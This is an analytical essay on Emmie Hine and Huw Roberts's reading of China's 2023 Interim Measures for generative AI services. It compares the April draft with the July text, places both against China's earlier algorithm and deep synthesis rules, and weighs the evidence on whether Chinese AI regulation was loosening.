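# Emmie Hine's analysis of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI

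## Emmie Hine's work and China's algorithm rules before 2023

On 13 July 2023, seven Chinese agencies, led by the country's internet regulator, published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures). These are binding rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. They were plainly milder than the draft the regulator had put out for comment in April. China's economy was in trouble at the time, and the "tech crackdown", a run of antitrust, data security and other actions against Chinese technology companies that began in late 2020, seemed to be easing. The softer text raised the question of whether China was retreating from regulating AI as well.

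Emmie Hine, a researcher on AI governance in China and elsewhere, took up that question with Huw Roberts, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute, in a 2023 article for East Asia Forum that Asia Times republished. They concluded that China was refining its balance between innovation and control, and that a significant relaxation was unlikely. The Interim Measures were China's third set of binding rules on algorithms and AI in under two years, so the strength of that conclusion depends a good deal on the rules already in place.

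### Hine's training and writings

Hine earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and Chinese at Williams College in the United States, then a master's at the Oxford Internet Institute with a thesis comparing American and Chinese AI governance. Hine then worked as a software engineer in Boston before doing a doctorate in law, science and technology at the University of Bologna and KU Leuven. The dissertation dealt mainly with the human rights effects of virtual and augmented reality, according to Just Security's contributor profile, *Emmie Hine*. By June 2026, Hine was a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, and a policy fellow at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, according to ChinaFile.

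At the Safe AI Forum, Hine writes the *China AI Bulletin*, a fortnightly digest of Chinese government filings, technical standards and lab releases. Hine also wrote a personal technology newsletter, the *Ethical Reckoner*, for almost five years before renaming it *The Tech Reckoner* at the start of 2026.

Hine's research on governance began with a comparison of European and American AI strategies, *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), written with six co-authors. In 2022, Hine turned to China in two pieces with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, one on national AI policies and one on deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of people). *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen* (Hine, 2023), a short conference paper from August 2023, returned to the comparison of the US and China, and a longer version followed in 2024.

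Of these, the policy comparison best shows how Hine works. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, combined close reading with simple text statistics. They scored each word in a policy document by how often it occurs there relative to a larger collection of texts, and kept the twenty highest-scoring words for each document. Seven words were in the top twenty for at least three quarters of the national Chinese documents, while no word was in the top twenty for that large a share of the sixteen American ones. They concluded that the Chinese documents were more consistent in focus.

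The inference is weaker than it looks. Their averages imply only four national Chinese documents, so a word had to appear in just three of them to count. In the American set, it had to appear in twelve of sixteen texts, which also came from three different presidencies.

Hine and Floridi used a program to search local Chinese AI plans for passages resembling a 2017 national action plan, and found over 400 substantial matches. Much of this was boilerplate, but Shenzhen and the Nansha district had both copied an entire section on healthcare research. Hine and Floridi wondered whether some localities had written their plans as a formality to show loyalty to the Party. They also found that the national documents were largely positive in tone and focused on innovation and industry. Those documents were mostly plans for developing AI, while the binding rules came from another part of the Chinese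 system that had different concerns.

### The regulator and its legal powers

That part is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces its origins to the Communist Party's propaganda apparatus. The State Council, China's cabinet, set up the CAC's predecessor in May 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online content and news. In 2014 that office merged with the staff of a new Party cybersecurity group chaired by Xi Jinping. Since a reorganisation in 2018, the CAC has formally been one institution with both a Party name and a state name, and it sits under the Party's Central Committee.

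The CAC's powers have spread well beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two 2021 laws, on data security and personal information, gave it coordinating authority over all three fields. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) points out that the CAC also directs several technical bodies, including the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened its first cybersecurity review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. It soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps. A year later, the CAC fined the company $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security.

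The CAC is habitually secretive. Unlike many Chinese regulators, it publishes no annual agenda of the rules it plans to write, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from the texts it releases. This helps explain why commentators gave so much weight to the differences between the April draft and the July text, which were among the few things they could measure.

Hine and Roberts describe the Interim Measures as a "new Chinese law" and as the first law anywhere aimed specifically at generative AI. The word "law" is acceptable in ordinary English, but the Interim Measures are not a law in Chinese legal terms. Laws in the strict sense come from the national legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee. A bill normally goes through review at three sessions, which takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. The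 State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and similar agencies issue "departmental rules", which must stay within the agencies' own powers and accord with the laws and regulations above them, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*.

The Interim Measures belong to this ministerial tier. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* correctly describes them as "a binding national regulation, not a law".

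Under the original Legislation Law, the power to make departmental rules belonged to ministries and other agencies directly under the State Council, and the CAC is arguably neither. DigiChina observed that the personal information law mentions "CAC provisions" where a Chinese statute would usually mention departmental rules, and asked what the CAC's rules were if not departmental rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) analysed a bill to amend the Legislation Law that provided for additional rulemaking bodies. In practice, the CAC has tended to draft its AI rules alone and issue the final versions jointly with ministries whose rulemaking power is undisputed.

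The loose use of "law" does little to weaken Hine and Roberts's case, since they treat a comprehensive AI law as something still to come. But the legal rank of the Interim Measures affects how to interpret their softening. The measures went from draft to final text in three months. An agency that can write rules that quickly can also tighten them quickly, so a milder ministerial text is weaker evidence of a lasting change of course than a milder statute would be.

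### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC's first AI rules covered the software that decides what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. It published a draft in August 2021 and signed the final provisions with three other agencies on 31 December. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. They do not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

Accounts of the rules' purpose differ. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* presents them as a response to public anger over price discrimination by online shops and the treatment of delivery workers. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts the control of information first. Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" through Chinese state media and found that it emerged in a backlash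 against news apps driven by algorithms. The main target was ByteDance's Toutiao, whose automated feeds threatened the Party's ability to choose which stories reached readers. Concern about delivery workers came later, after a 2020 magazine article showed how routing software exploited and endangered them.

Sheehan's account is more convincing because it explains both the order in which the concerns appeared and why the finished text is such a mixture. Companies must "actively transmit positive energy" and have staff intervene in lists of trending topics to make them fit "mainstream value orientations". They must also respect workers' right to fair pay and rest where an algorithm sets their schedules, and must not charge unreasonably different prices based on a customer's characteristics. Users gained the right to switch recommendations off, delete the tags used to profile them, and get an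 explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests.

The most important part of the rules for what followed, though, was an administrative tool called algorithm filing. Companies must register an algorithm with the CAC if it can influence public opinion or has "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it could move people to act together. The company submits details of how it trains and uses the algorithm, including the datasets, and completes a report assessing the algorithm's security (the Chinese word, *anquan*, also means safety). The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing.

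Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, compares the registry to scaffolding because each new set of rules can use it and officials gain experience with every round. By Asia Society's count, 85 per cent of new registrations before April 2023 were for recommendation, search or filtering algorithms. Generative systems would soon enter the same registry.

### Deep synthesis and the deepfake commentary

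The second set of rules began with concern about deepfakes. Face-swapping videos had caught the Chinese public's attention, and between 2017 and 2019 the Party came to see them as a major threat to its control of information. The tech company Tencent popularised a blander and broader term, "deep synthesis", which regulators adopted. Both the CAC's draft of January 2022 and the final provisions cover technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC and two ministries signed the final provisions on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023.

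Labelling was the main new tool. All generated or edited content must carry a digital watermark that identifies it as synthetic. Where content might confuse or mislead the public, the company must also add a conspicuous label. The draft already applied the labelling duty to "smart dialogue" and automated writing services, as the law firm Zhong Lun's *China's Draft Legislation on Deep Synthesis Technologies* noted. Regulators were therefore planning to cover chatbots months before ChatGPT was released.

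The other duties deal with misuse and politics. Users must register under their real names. Companies must review what users ask for and what the system returns, by machine or by hand, and must remind anyone editing a person's face or voice to get that person's consent. They may not produce or spread "fake news". Tools that edit faces or voices, or that can produce content touching national security or the nation's image, need a security assessment, which the company may run itself or commission from outside. The requirement to file algorithms carried over from the earlier rules. Digital Policy Alert's *China* translates one of the aims in the first article as promoting "core socialist values", the Party's official list of values.

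In July 2022, while these rules were still a draft, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that China was pushing ahead of the European Union and the United States in regulating synthetic content. The draft would give platforms more responsibility for preserving social stability, which could reduce online freedoms. Hine and Floridi took the draft as evidence that the Party was prepared to protect itself against the particular threats that new technologies pose.

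Sheehan's later research supports the emphasis on stability, since it also finds that the first impulse came from Party worries about online content. It also shows that the Party did not act alone, because academics, journalists and company researchers shaped both sets of rules as they moved through the bureaucracy, and the name of the second set came from Tencent. The weak economy in 2023 gave the government reasons to lighten the burden on companies, but if Hine and Floridi were right about the motive, it did not make fabricated or politically awkward content less threatening to the Party.

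Both sets of rules appeared during what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Crackdown Era" of Chinese AI policy, which ran from 2020 to late 2022 and was followed by a looser "Catch-Up Era." The crackdown influenced the rules and may have sped them up, but it did not start them, so its end is not in itself a reason to expect them to fade. Sheehan connects the ban on using algorithms for anti-competitive practices to the 2021 campaign against the big platforms. But the worries about Toutiao and deepfakes go back to 2017 and the years just after, when the state was otherwise regulating AI very little. Also in 2017, the State Council's national AI plan set out a timetable for AI governance rules running to 2030.

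### The arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after Chinese regulators signed the deep synthesis rules. The rules already covered most forms of generative AI, including text, but officials had written them mainly with deepfakes and misinformation in mind, whereas ChatGPT was a general-purpose system that could answer questions on almost anything.

That breadth made generative AI awkward for the Party. A news app spreads articles that already exist, so its staff can remove one or move another up a list of trending topics. A chatbot composes a new answer for each user, based on patterns in an enormous body of training text, and nobody can review that answer before the user asks the question. A watermark helps little, because it only identifies the text as machine-written and doesn't change its political content. Asia Society lists the threat to the Party's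 control over information first among the problems that generative AI created for Beijing, and adds concerns about privacy, safety and fairness.

Nikkei Asia reported that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group, the payments company, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Domestic products were harder to regulate. Chinese companies were rushing to build their own versions, and the government wanted them to succeed because it saw generative AI as a source of economic growth and as part of its technological rivalry with the United States. The CAC therefore had to control what these systems produced without crippling the companies that made them. Its first attempt, the draft of 11 April 2023, strongly favoured control.

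## From the April 2023 draft to the July 2023 rules

The April draft had 21 articles and came from the CAC alone. The final text has 24, and six more agencies signed it: the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. Sun and Zeng compare the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They report that the comment period closed on 10 May and that the CAC approved the measures internally on 23 May. They think several changes came from objections by companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, by legal experts, and by research institutes tied to the industry ministry.

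In their Asia Times article, Hine and Roberts mention four changes. The final text dropped a three-month deadline for dealing with illegal content and a requirement that training data and outputs be "truthful and accurate". It also clarified that the rules apply only to public-facing systems, and it gave development and innovation equal weight with security and governance. The list is fair for a short article, but the final text replaced both dropped provisions with milder or different duties, and it is stricter than the draft in several places they don't discuss.

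The comparison below uses two English translations. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April text as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. China Law Translate produced the translation of the July text, which AGORA reproduces as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
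|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services to the public; unclear on research | Services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it | "Effective measures" to increase it |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
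| Prohibited output | Filter it; prevent a repeat within three months | Promptly stop and remove it, retrain the model, report to the authorities |
| Fines in the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Labelling | Follow the deep synthesis rules | Same |
| Development and security | Support for innovation, no stated balance | Equal weight, with graded supervision |

### Which services the rules cover

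In the English translation, the draft applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and to the provision of services to the public. In DigiChina's specialist forum on the draft, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner, one of the translators, remarked that it would be unusual to hold researchers to such standards. She added that every later article dealt only with providers.

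The puzzle may come from the translation. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argued that under the Chinese sentence, the rules apply only if a service is provided to the public. The grammar of the original supports this reading, so the draft probably never covered pure research. Hine and Roberts's word "clarified" is therefore apt.

The new exemption matters more for business. Article 2 of the final text excludes companies, universities, industry associations and cultural institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. For example, the rules do not apply to a bank that builds a system to help its own staff draft memos.

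It is less clear whether the rules cover a firm that sells other businesses access to its model. The definition of a provider includes anyone who offers a service through a programmable interface, which lets other companies' software call on the model. Sun and Zeng point to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that favoured not regulating supply between organisations. The Interim Measures do not define "the public", but Abiri and Huang (2023) note in *A Red Flag?* that in Chinese criminal and administrative law the term can include companies, and that the test is whether the recipients are fixed in advance. That test would exempt a system built for one named client, but not an interface open to any business that signs up.

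The final text also added a provision on services from outside the mainland. If one breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

### Prohibited content

The draft required generated content to "reflect" core socialist values. Article 4 of the final text requires anyone providing or using generative AI to "uphold" them, which extends the duty to users.

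Both versions ban violent and obscene material, content that promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, and content that incites separatism, subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system. The July list adds content that endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It drops the draft's vaguest category, anything that "may upset economic order or social order", and ties the list to content that existing laws and administrative regulations prohibit. It also replaces "false information" with "fake and harmful information", which suggests that harmless mistakes are no longer banned.

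This change gave companies some legal certainty. Under the draft, a chatbot's pessimistic answer about the property market could have fallen under the clause on economic order, whereas a company can now at least ask which law the answer breaks. However, the list of named political offences grew.

The rules on discrimination changed less than early reports implied. Article 4 of the draft already listed eight grounds, and the final text added health. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, wrote on the day of publication that the draft had mentioned only race, nationality and sex, which is true only of its Article 12. The final text may also have dropped race. The official answers to journalists' questions, posted as Fushun Municipal Government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, list ethnicity but have no separate word for race, though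 the English translation of the measures adds one.

### Accuracy and training data

Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", and Article 7 required providers to be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data.

Neither requirement was realistic. Kimball Chen, a student editor, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that language models have no built-in way to distinguish true statements in their training text from false ones. Matt Sheehan noted there that the demand for truth made sense for text but not for images. Toner expected the data clause to do the most damage, because developers were already short of training data and would struggle to collect enough that met the standard.

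The final text covers the same two subjects with weaker verbs. Providers must take "effective measures" to increase the accuracy and reliability of their outputs, in a way that suits the type of service, and to increase the quality of their training data, including its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. They therefore still have a duty to work towards accuracy. Hine and Roberts are right that providers no longer have to ensure truthful data and outputs, but a reader could easily conclude from their sentence that the rules had dropped accuracy altogether.

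Scholars disagree about how much weaker the new duty is. Sun and Zeng see a shift from judging results to judging conduct, so that a provider who takes sensible steps complies even if errors remain. Abiri and Huang doubt this, arguing that under Chinese law, whether measures are "effective" usually depends on their outcome. They cite the noise pollution law, which requires anyone who emits noise to take effective measures to reduce it. They add that the Interim Measures contain no exemption for a provider who took enough care.

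The missing exemption is a real gap, but one noise law is weak evidence for a general claim about Chinese drafting. Even a test based on outcomes would now be a test of improvement, and a company can show that its chatbot makes fewer errors than it did last year, though it could never have shown that the chatbot makes none.

The other data rules survived largely intact:

- **Lawful sources.** The draft made providers responsible for the legality of their data sources. Laney Zhang (2023), in the Law Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, reported that this language had gone. The wording did go, but Article 7 still requires data from lawful sources and extends the duty to foundation models, the large general models on which companies build particular products. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) identifies this as the first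 appearance of the concept in the rules.
- **Intellectual property.** The draft barred training data that contained infringing content. The final text forbids providers to infringe other people's rights, which shifts attention from what is in the dataset to what the company does with it. It leaves open whether training on copyrighted text is itself an infringement.
- **Personal information.** Both versions require the person's consent or another ground that the law recognises.

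Where people label data by hand, both texts also require clear labelling rules, training for the staff and spot checks of their work.

### Security assessment and algorithm filing

Article 6 of the draft required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any generative AI service could open to the public. The assessment came from existing rules for online services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Sun and Zeng observed that this treated every public generative AI service as if it had that power. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the assessment to services that actually had it.

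Article 17 of the final text limits the security assessment and algorithm filing requirements to services that can influence public opinion. A tool that removes the background from photographs is plausibly exempt, while a chatbot that will discuss the news almost certainly isn't. The Interim Measures don't define the threshold between them, so the value of the change depends on how broadly the CAC interprets influence over public opinion.

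The July rules also dropped the words requiring assessment "before" launch, as Jia and Wang noticed. Companies don't seem to have treated this as permission to launch first and file later. By 4 September 2023, three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer services to the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven had to file or whether some did so as a precaution. The law firm Haldanes describes a later system with separate filings for generative AI models and for algorithms, though Article 17 mentions only the algorithm filing.

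The draft let regulators demand any information that might affect users' trust or choices, including descriptions of the training data and the underlying algorithms. Article 19 of the final text instead requires providers to explain their data sources, labelling rules and algorithms when officials inspect them, and to give any necessary technical and data support. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

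### Illegal output and penalties

Article 15 of the draft required a provider to filter output that broke the rules once it found the output or learned of it from a user. The provider then had three months to prevent the model from generating it again, for instance by further training. The draft set no deadline for the filtering, although Hine and Roberts describe the rule as three months to rectify illegal content.

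Article 14 of the final text applies to "illegal content", a narrower trigger than any breach of the measures. The provider must promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the model through retraining or similar means, and report to the authorities. Retraining therefore remains a duty, although Sun and Zeng omit it from their account of the article. The duty to report is new. It also applies when a provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, in which case the provider must also warn, restrict or cut off that user and keep the records. The draft only required the provider to suspend or end the service.

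In *财经三人谈* (Li, Yao and Ou, 2023), a three-way commentary for the news site Huanqiu, Li Aijun likens Article 14 to a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they respond properly to a problem. This interpretation is generous, because Article 14 sets out what a provider must do but contains nothing about protection for providers that comply, and Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content.

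The final rules dropped the draft's own fines, which were small. Both versions refer first to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Under the draft, the authorities could have imposed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $13,900 at the time, only where those laws didn't cover the violation, and only if the provider refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. The personal information law alone allows fines of up to one million yuan on companies that refuse to correct a violation, as Abiri and Huang point out. The final text drops the power to terminate a service but keeps the power to suspend one, which would cost a large company far more than the draft's fine.

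### Users' names and data

The final text dropped the draft's requirement that users give their real identities. Jia and Wang concluded that people could now technically use these services anonymously. This is doubtful, because the dropped clause only repeated a requirement from the Cybersecurity Law, and the deep synthesis rules, which already covered chatbots, had their own real-name rule.

Two other deletions were more substantive. The final text dropped the draft's ban on providers building profiles of users from what they typed. It also narrowed the requirement to guard against excessive reliance or addiction, which had covered all users, to minors. However, the final text forbids collecting unnecessary personal information and gives people the right to see, copy, correct and delete their data.

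### Development, security and graded supervision

Article 3 of the final text commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, home-grown chips and software, shared computing power and public platforms for training data. The draft had supported innovation in only one article. Article 1 now includes the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress among the laws on which the rules are based, and adds national security to their aims.

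These clauses give companies little they could enforce, because they "encourage" and "promote", and an agency that does nothing does not breach them. Graded supervision, under which riskier services would face stricter rules, also depends on further rulemaking. Article 16 requires the agencies to write rules by type and grade, but the Interim Measures define no grades.

The additional signatories may matter more in practice. They gave the planning, science and industry agencies, whose job is to promote AI, a say in the rules, and Sun and Zeng infer from this that the CAC became less prominent. But the CAC still controls entry to the market, since it receives algorithm filings and decides whether to act against foreign services.

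### A public chatbot under each text

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a general-purpose chatbot. It further trains an openly available foundation model on scraped web pages and a licensed newspaper archive.

Under the April draft, the company must be able to ensure that the millions of web pages it uses for training are true, accurate and objective, and that none contains infringing material. A single pirated novel or a forum full of rumours would put it in breach. It is also responsible for the legality of the data used to train the original model, which that model's developers may never have disclosed. Before launch, it must submit a security assessment to the CAC, file its algorithm and arrange to collect users' real names.

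A month after launch, a user reports that the chatbot has produced a passage calling for a province to secede. The company filters the passage and has three months to stop the model from producing it again. Another user reports that the chatbot gave the wrong year for a treaty. That answer also breaks the rules, which require outputs to be true and accurate, so the same deadline applies. A chatbot used by millions would make such errors every day, so the company could never fully comply.

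Under the final text, the company needs to show that it obtained the data and the foundation model lawfully, did not infringe anyone's rights, had a legal ground for using personal information, and took effective steps to improve the quality of its data. The rumours on the forum are no longer a breach in themselves. Because the chatbot will discuss public affairs with anyone, the company almost certainly still needs the security assessment and the algorithm filing. If it had kept the chatbot for its own employees, the Interim Measures would not apply at all.

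When the user reports the passage on secession, the company must promptly stop and remove the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. It must also respond to the user within a time limit it has published in advance. If it finds that the user deliberately prompted the chatbot to write separatist propaganda, it must act against the user, keep the records and report that too. The wrong treaty date is not illegal content, so the company doesn't have to report it or retrain the model, though it should be working to reduce such errors.

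## Hine and Roberts's case that China was not relaxing regulation

Roberts, the first author, and Hine published "The future of AI policy in China" in September 2023, a few weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. They start from two signs that China might be loosening its control of AI: the weaker final text of the measures and the easing of the tech crackdown. They accept both points, but in the Asia Times version they call them "red herrings" because neither is a good guide to where Chinese AI policy is heading.

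Other commentators gave the softer text more weight. According to Dawn's *China’s new rules on AI-generated content* (2023), Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, wrote that many of the strictest controls now yielded to promoting the AI industry. Daum thought Beijing might see itself as being in an AI race and having to stay competitive. *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from the German think tank MERICS, presents the revision as a defeat for the CAC, which "had to back down" because its focus on security clashed with China's economic and geopolitical ambitions. The China Project's view was closer to that of Hine and Roberts. It described control as the main purpose of the rules and the revisions as a way to leave space for development.

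These views conflict less than they seem to, because Daum and MERICS were explaining recent changes to one text, while Roberts and Hine were predicting what regulators would do over the following years.

### Softened drafts

Roberts and Hine first argue that Chinese AI rules often change after consultation. For example, the 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms lost its explicit protections against discrimination, but the CAC still later wrote two more sets of rules. They admit that the 2023 cuts were arguably deeper. MERICS ranks the Interim Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history.

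But such revisions can be informative even if they are common. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treats them as policy signals. Chinese officials and judges have wide discretion and answer to the leadership, so they and investors study legal changes for hints of what the leadership wants. The first draft of China's E-Commerce Law, for instance, had eight provisions protecting data. Most disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them, and Zhang thinks the more lenient law helped online shopping grow. In September 2023, the month of Roberts and Hine's article, the CAC proposed dropping security assessments for most transfers of data abroad. Softened drafts may be common in China because regulators often give way to business.

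Zhang also concedes that interim rules are a weak commitment, which makes the signal less valuable in the long run. Zhang expects the government to act decisively once an AI risk becomes obvious. Both accounts could be right, since Zhang is mainly describing the short term and Roberts and Hine the long term.

Roberts and Hine could have made a better argument for their position by comparing the final text with the rules already in force, which is how to tell whether regulation loosened over time. Comparing the draft with the final text mostly measures the gap between what the CAC wanted and what the rest of the government would accept. The deep synthesis rules largely neglected the training of large models, as Abiri and Huang point out, and the Interim Measures added duties on the sources and quality of training data. A Chinese chatbot company therefore had more obligations at the end of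 August 2023 than at the beginning. Zhang also notes that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect.

The bargaining did shift power within the government. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) point out that the state planning agency signed the measures second, after the CAC, and that signature order is one measure of an agency's influence in China. But the CAC kept control of what chatbots may say.

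### The plan for an AI law

Roberts and Hine's second reason is that the government was still working to strengthen AI regulation. They cite an early draft that could become a comprehensive AI law. They don't name it, but it is almost certainly the model law that a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published in August 2023. An editor's note in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) calls it an "unofficial scholars' draft".

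The draft's main tool is a "negative list" of AI activities that would require a government permit. Other activities would need only a filing. The draft would also create a National AI Office, partly to stop agencies from fighting over authority, and require foundation model developers to have a mostly external body report on them every year.

A scholars' draft is weak evidence of what the government intends. According to DigiChina's *Forum* on the model law, a government office once asked scholars to work on a personal information law. They produced a draft in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text survives in the law that took effect in 2021. In 2019, Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led another expert draft of the same law and then took part in the entire legislative process. The final law bears some similarity to that draft, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's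 *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). By 2019, however, the government had already resumed work on the law, so the scholars were contributing to an existing effort.

The State Council's May 2023 announcement that it would work towards an AI law was much better evidence, because it came from the government itself. But it was only an announcement, not a bill, and Singer and Sheehan report that China later delayed the law as it prioritized growth.

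A comprehensive AI law would not necessarily be strict, and could be looser in some respects than the rules it replaced. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what went on the negative list. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that clear obligations would improve the business environment. A second scholars' draft, which appeared in 2024, would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

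### The tech crackdown

Roberts and Hine also object to the label "tech crackdown" because commentators apply it to policies that involved different agencies, targets and justifications. The end of one policy need not affect the others. They consider the investigations of technology companies largely reactive and apparently finished. They also mention seemingly extra-legal measures, such as those that led Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma to disappear from public view after he criticised regulators. Regulating AI, by contrast, was a long-standing Chinese aim that Roberts and Hine expected to continue.

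Zhang's account of how the crackdown began complicates this argument. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to contribute at least 30 per cent of any loan they funded jointly with a bank. The next day, the financial technology company Ant Group had to suspend its stock market listing. About a week later, the antitrust authority published draft guidelines for online platforms. Regulators of banking, data security, education and other fields then took their own actions. Zhang thinks the two drafts signalled to the whole bureaucracy that it was time to rein in the platforms.

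If Zhang is right, the number of agencies does not show that their policies were independent. The agencies that tightened their rules in response to one signal, including the CAC, could loosen them in response to another. By 2023 the leadership had an economic reason to send a different signal. Singer and Sheehan report that economic growth fell from 8.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and that youth unemployment was 21.3 per cent in June 2023.

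Roberts and Hine are still right that the AI rules had separate and older origins. The end of the campaign could have made officials less eager to enforce those rules but no less interested in writing new ones. Roberts and Hine discuss texts and legislative plans but give no evidence of how strictly the CAC was applying its AI rules.

### The cost to industry

Roberts and Hine accepted that China's early AI rules, together with the memory of the crackdown, could have a chilling effect on the industry in the short term. American export controls made this worse by restricting access to the most powerful chips and forcing Chinese companies to find workarounds. The government was offering finance and computing power and had reorganised ministries to promote innovation, but Roberts and Hine were unsure how much this would help. Singer and Sheehan later judged that the first round of chip controls,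 in October 2022, had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the restrictions.

In *AI in Chains*, a late 2023 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Ciel Qi explains how the rules could stall Chinese AI. Censoring training data makes it less varied, which can make models worse. A draft technical standard supporting the Interim Measures would have required companies to blacklist datasets in which more than five per cent of the content was illegal or harmful. Companies would also have to evaluate and certify the people who label their data. These requirements would burden small companies most, and by one estimate such companies made up 44.2 per cent of those that had filed algorithms. Users might also avoid services that have to report them for illegal activity. Qi adds that a slowdown is not inevitable, since regulators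 could still amend the measures and soften the standard.

Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, expected the rules to help the industry, at least in the short term. The CAC approved chatbots from eight companies within two weeks of the measures taking effect, and Zhang predicted that regulators and courts would be lenient. This argument is convincing when applied to large companies with money and compliance staff, such as Baidu and SenseTime, but it doesn't resolve Qi's concern about small ones. MERICS also saw little danger to innovation, partly because the rules exempt tools that are not offered to the public. It mentions Huawei's Pangu models, which can help find faults in rail freight carriages.

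Abiri and Huang see the slowdown as deliberate. They argue that Chinese regulators tolerated rule-breaking by internet companies in the early years, turned to prevention when the political stakes rose, and applied the same caution to generative AI in the Interim Measures. This is hard to reconcile with the final text, which exempts research and internal use and promises support for chips and shared computing power. Abiri and Huang also acknowledge that regulators made substantial changes in response to criticism. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that regulators were willing to delay public chatbots to limit political risk.

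### Protection and political control

In return for these costs, Roberts and Hine expect AI regulation to reduce harm to individuals, limit disruption to social stability and help China lead internationally. They cite watermarks on AI-generated content as a useful safeguard and consider them essential against misinformation. They also think China could gain a competitive edge by shaping international standards, but they don't name any standard it had already influenced.

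Hine and Roberts treat protecting individuals and preserving social stability as parts of the same effort, and they never mention censorship. Hine and Floridi had been more direct about the harm to online freedoms in their deepfake commentary a year earlier.

The two aims overlap. A label on a cloned voice can protect someone from a scam and help the state contain rumours. Liu Yanhong, an influential criminal law professor whom Abiri and Huang cite, worried that false or biased answers from chatbots could erode social trust and lead to unrest. MERICS warns against treating censorship as the only motive, since regulators are also concerned about scams and AI-generated drug prescriptions.

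The aims conflict when information is true but politically unwelcome. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains why a local bank has frozen its customers' deposits. The explanation helps the customers, but an official who fears a protest outside the bank would prefer that the chatbot withhold it.

Roberts and Hine's conclusion holds for only one of the two aims. Zhang describes a two-track approach, with strict control of information and lenient regulation of the industry. Zhang also finds that the Interim Measures offer the public little protection because they mostly repeat existing laws and leave important copyright questions open. The revisions to the April draft fit this pattern, lengthening the list of political offences but removing or narrowing several safeguards for users. China therefore did relax its protection of individuals compared with the draft, and Roberts and Hine claim such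 protection as one of the main benefits of firm regulation.

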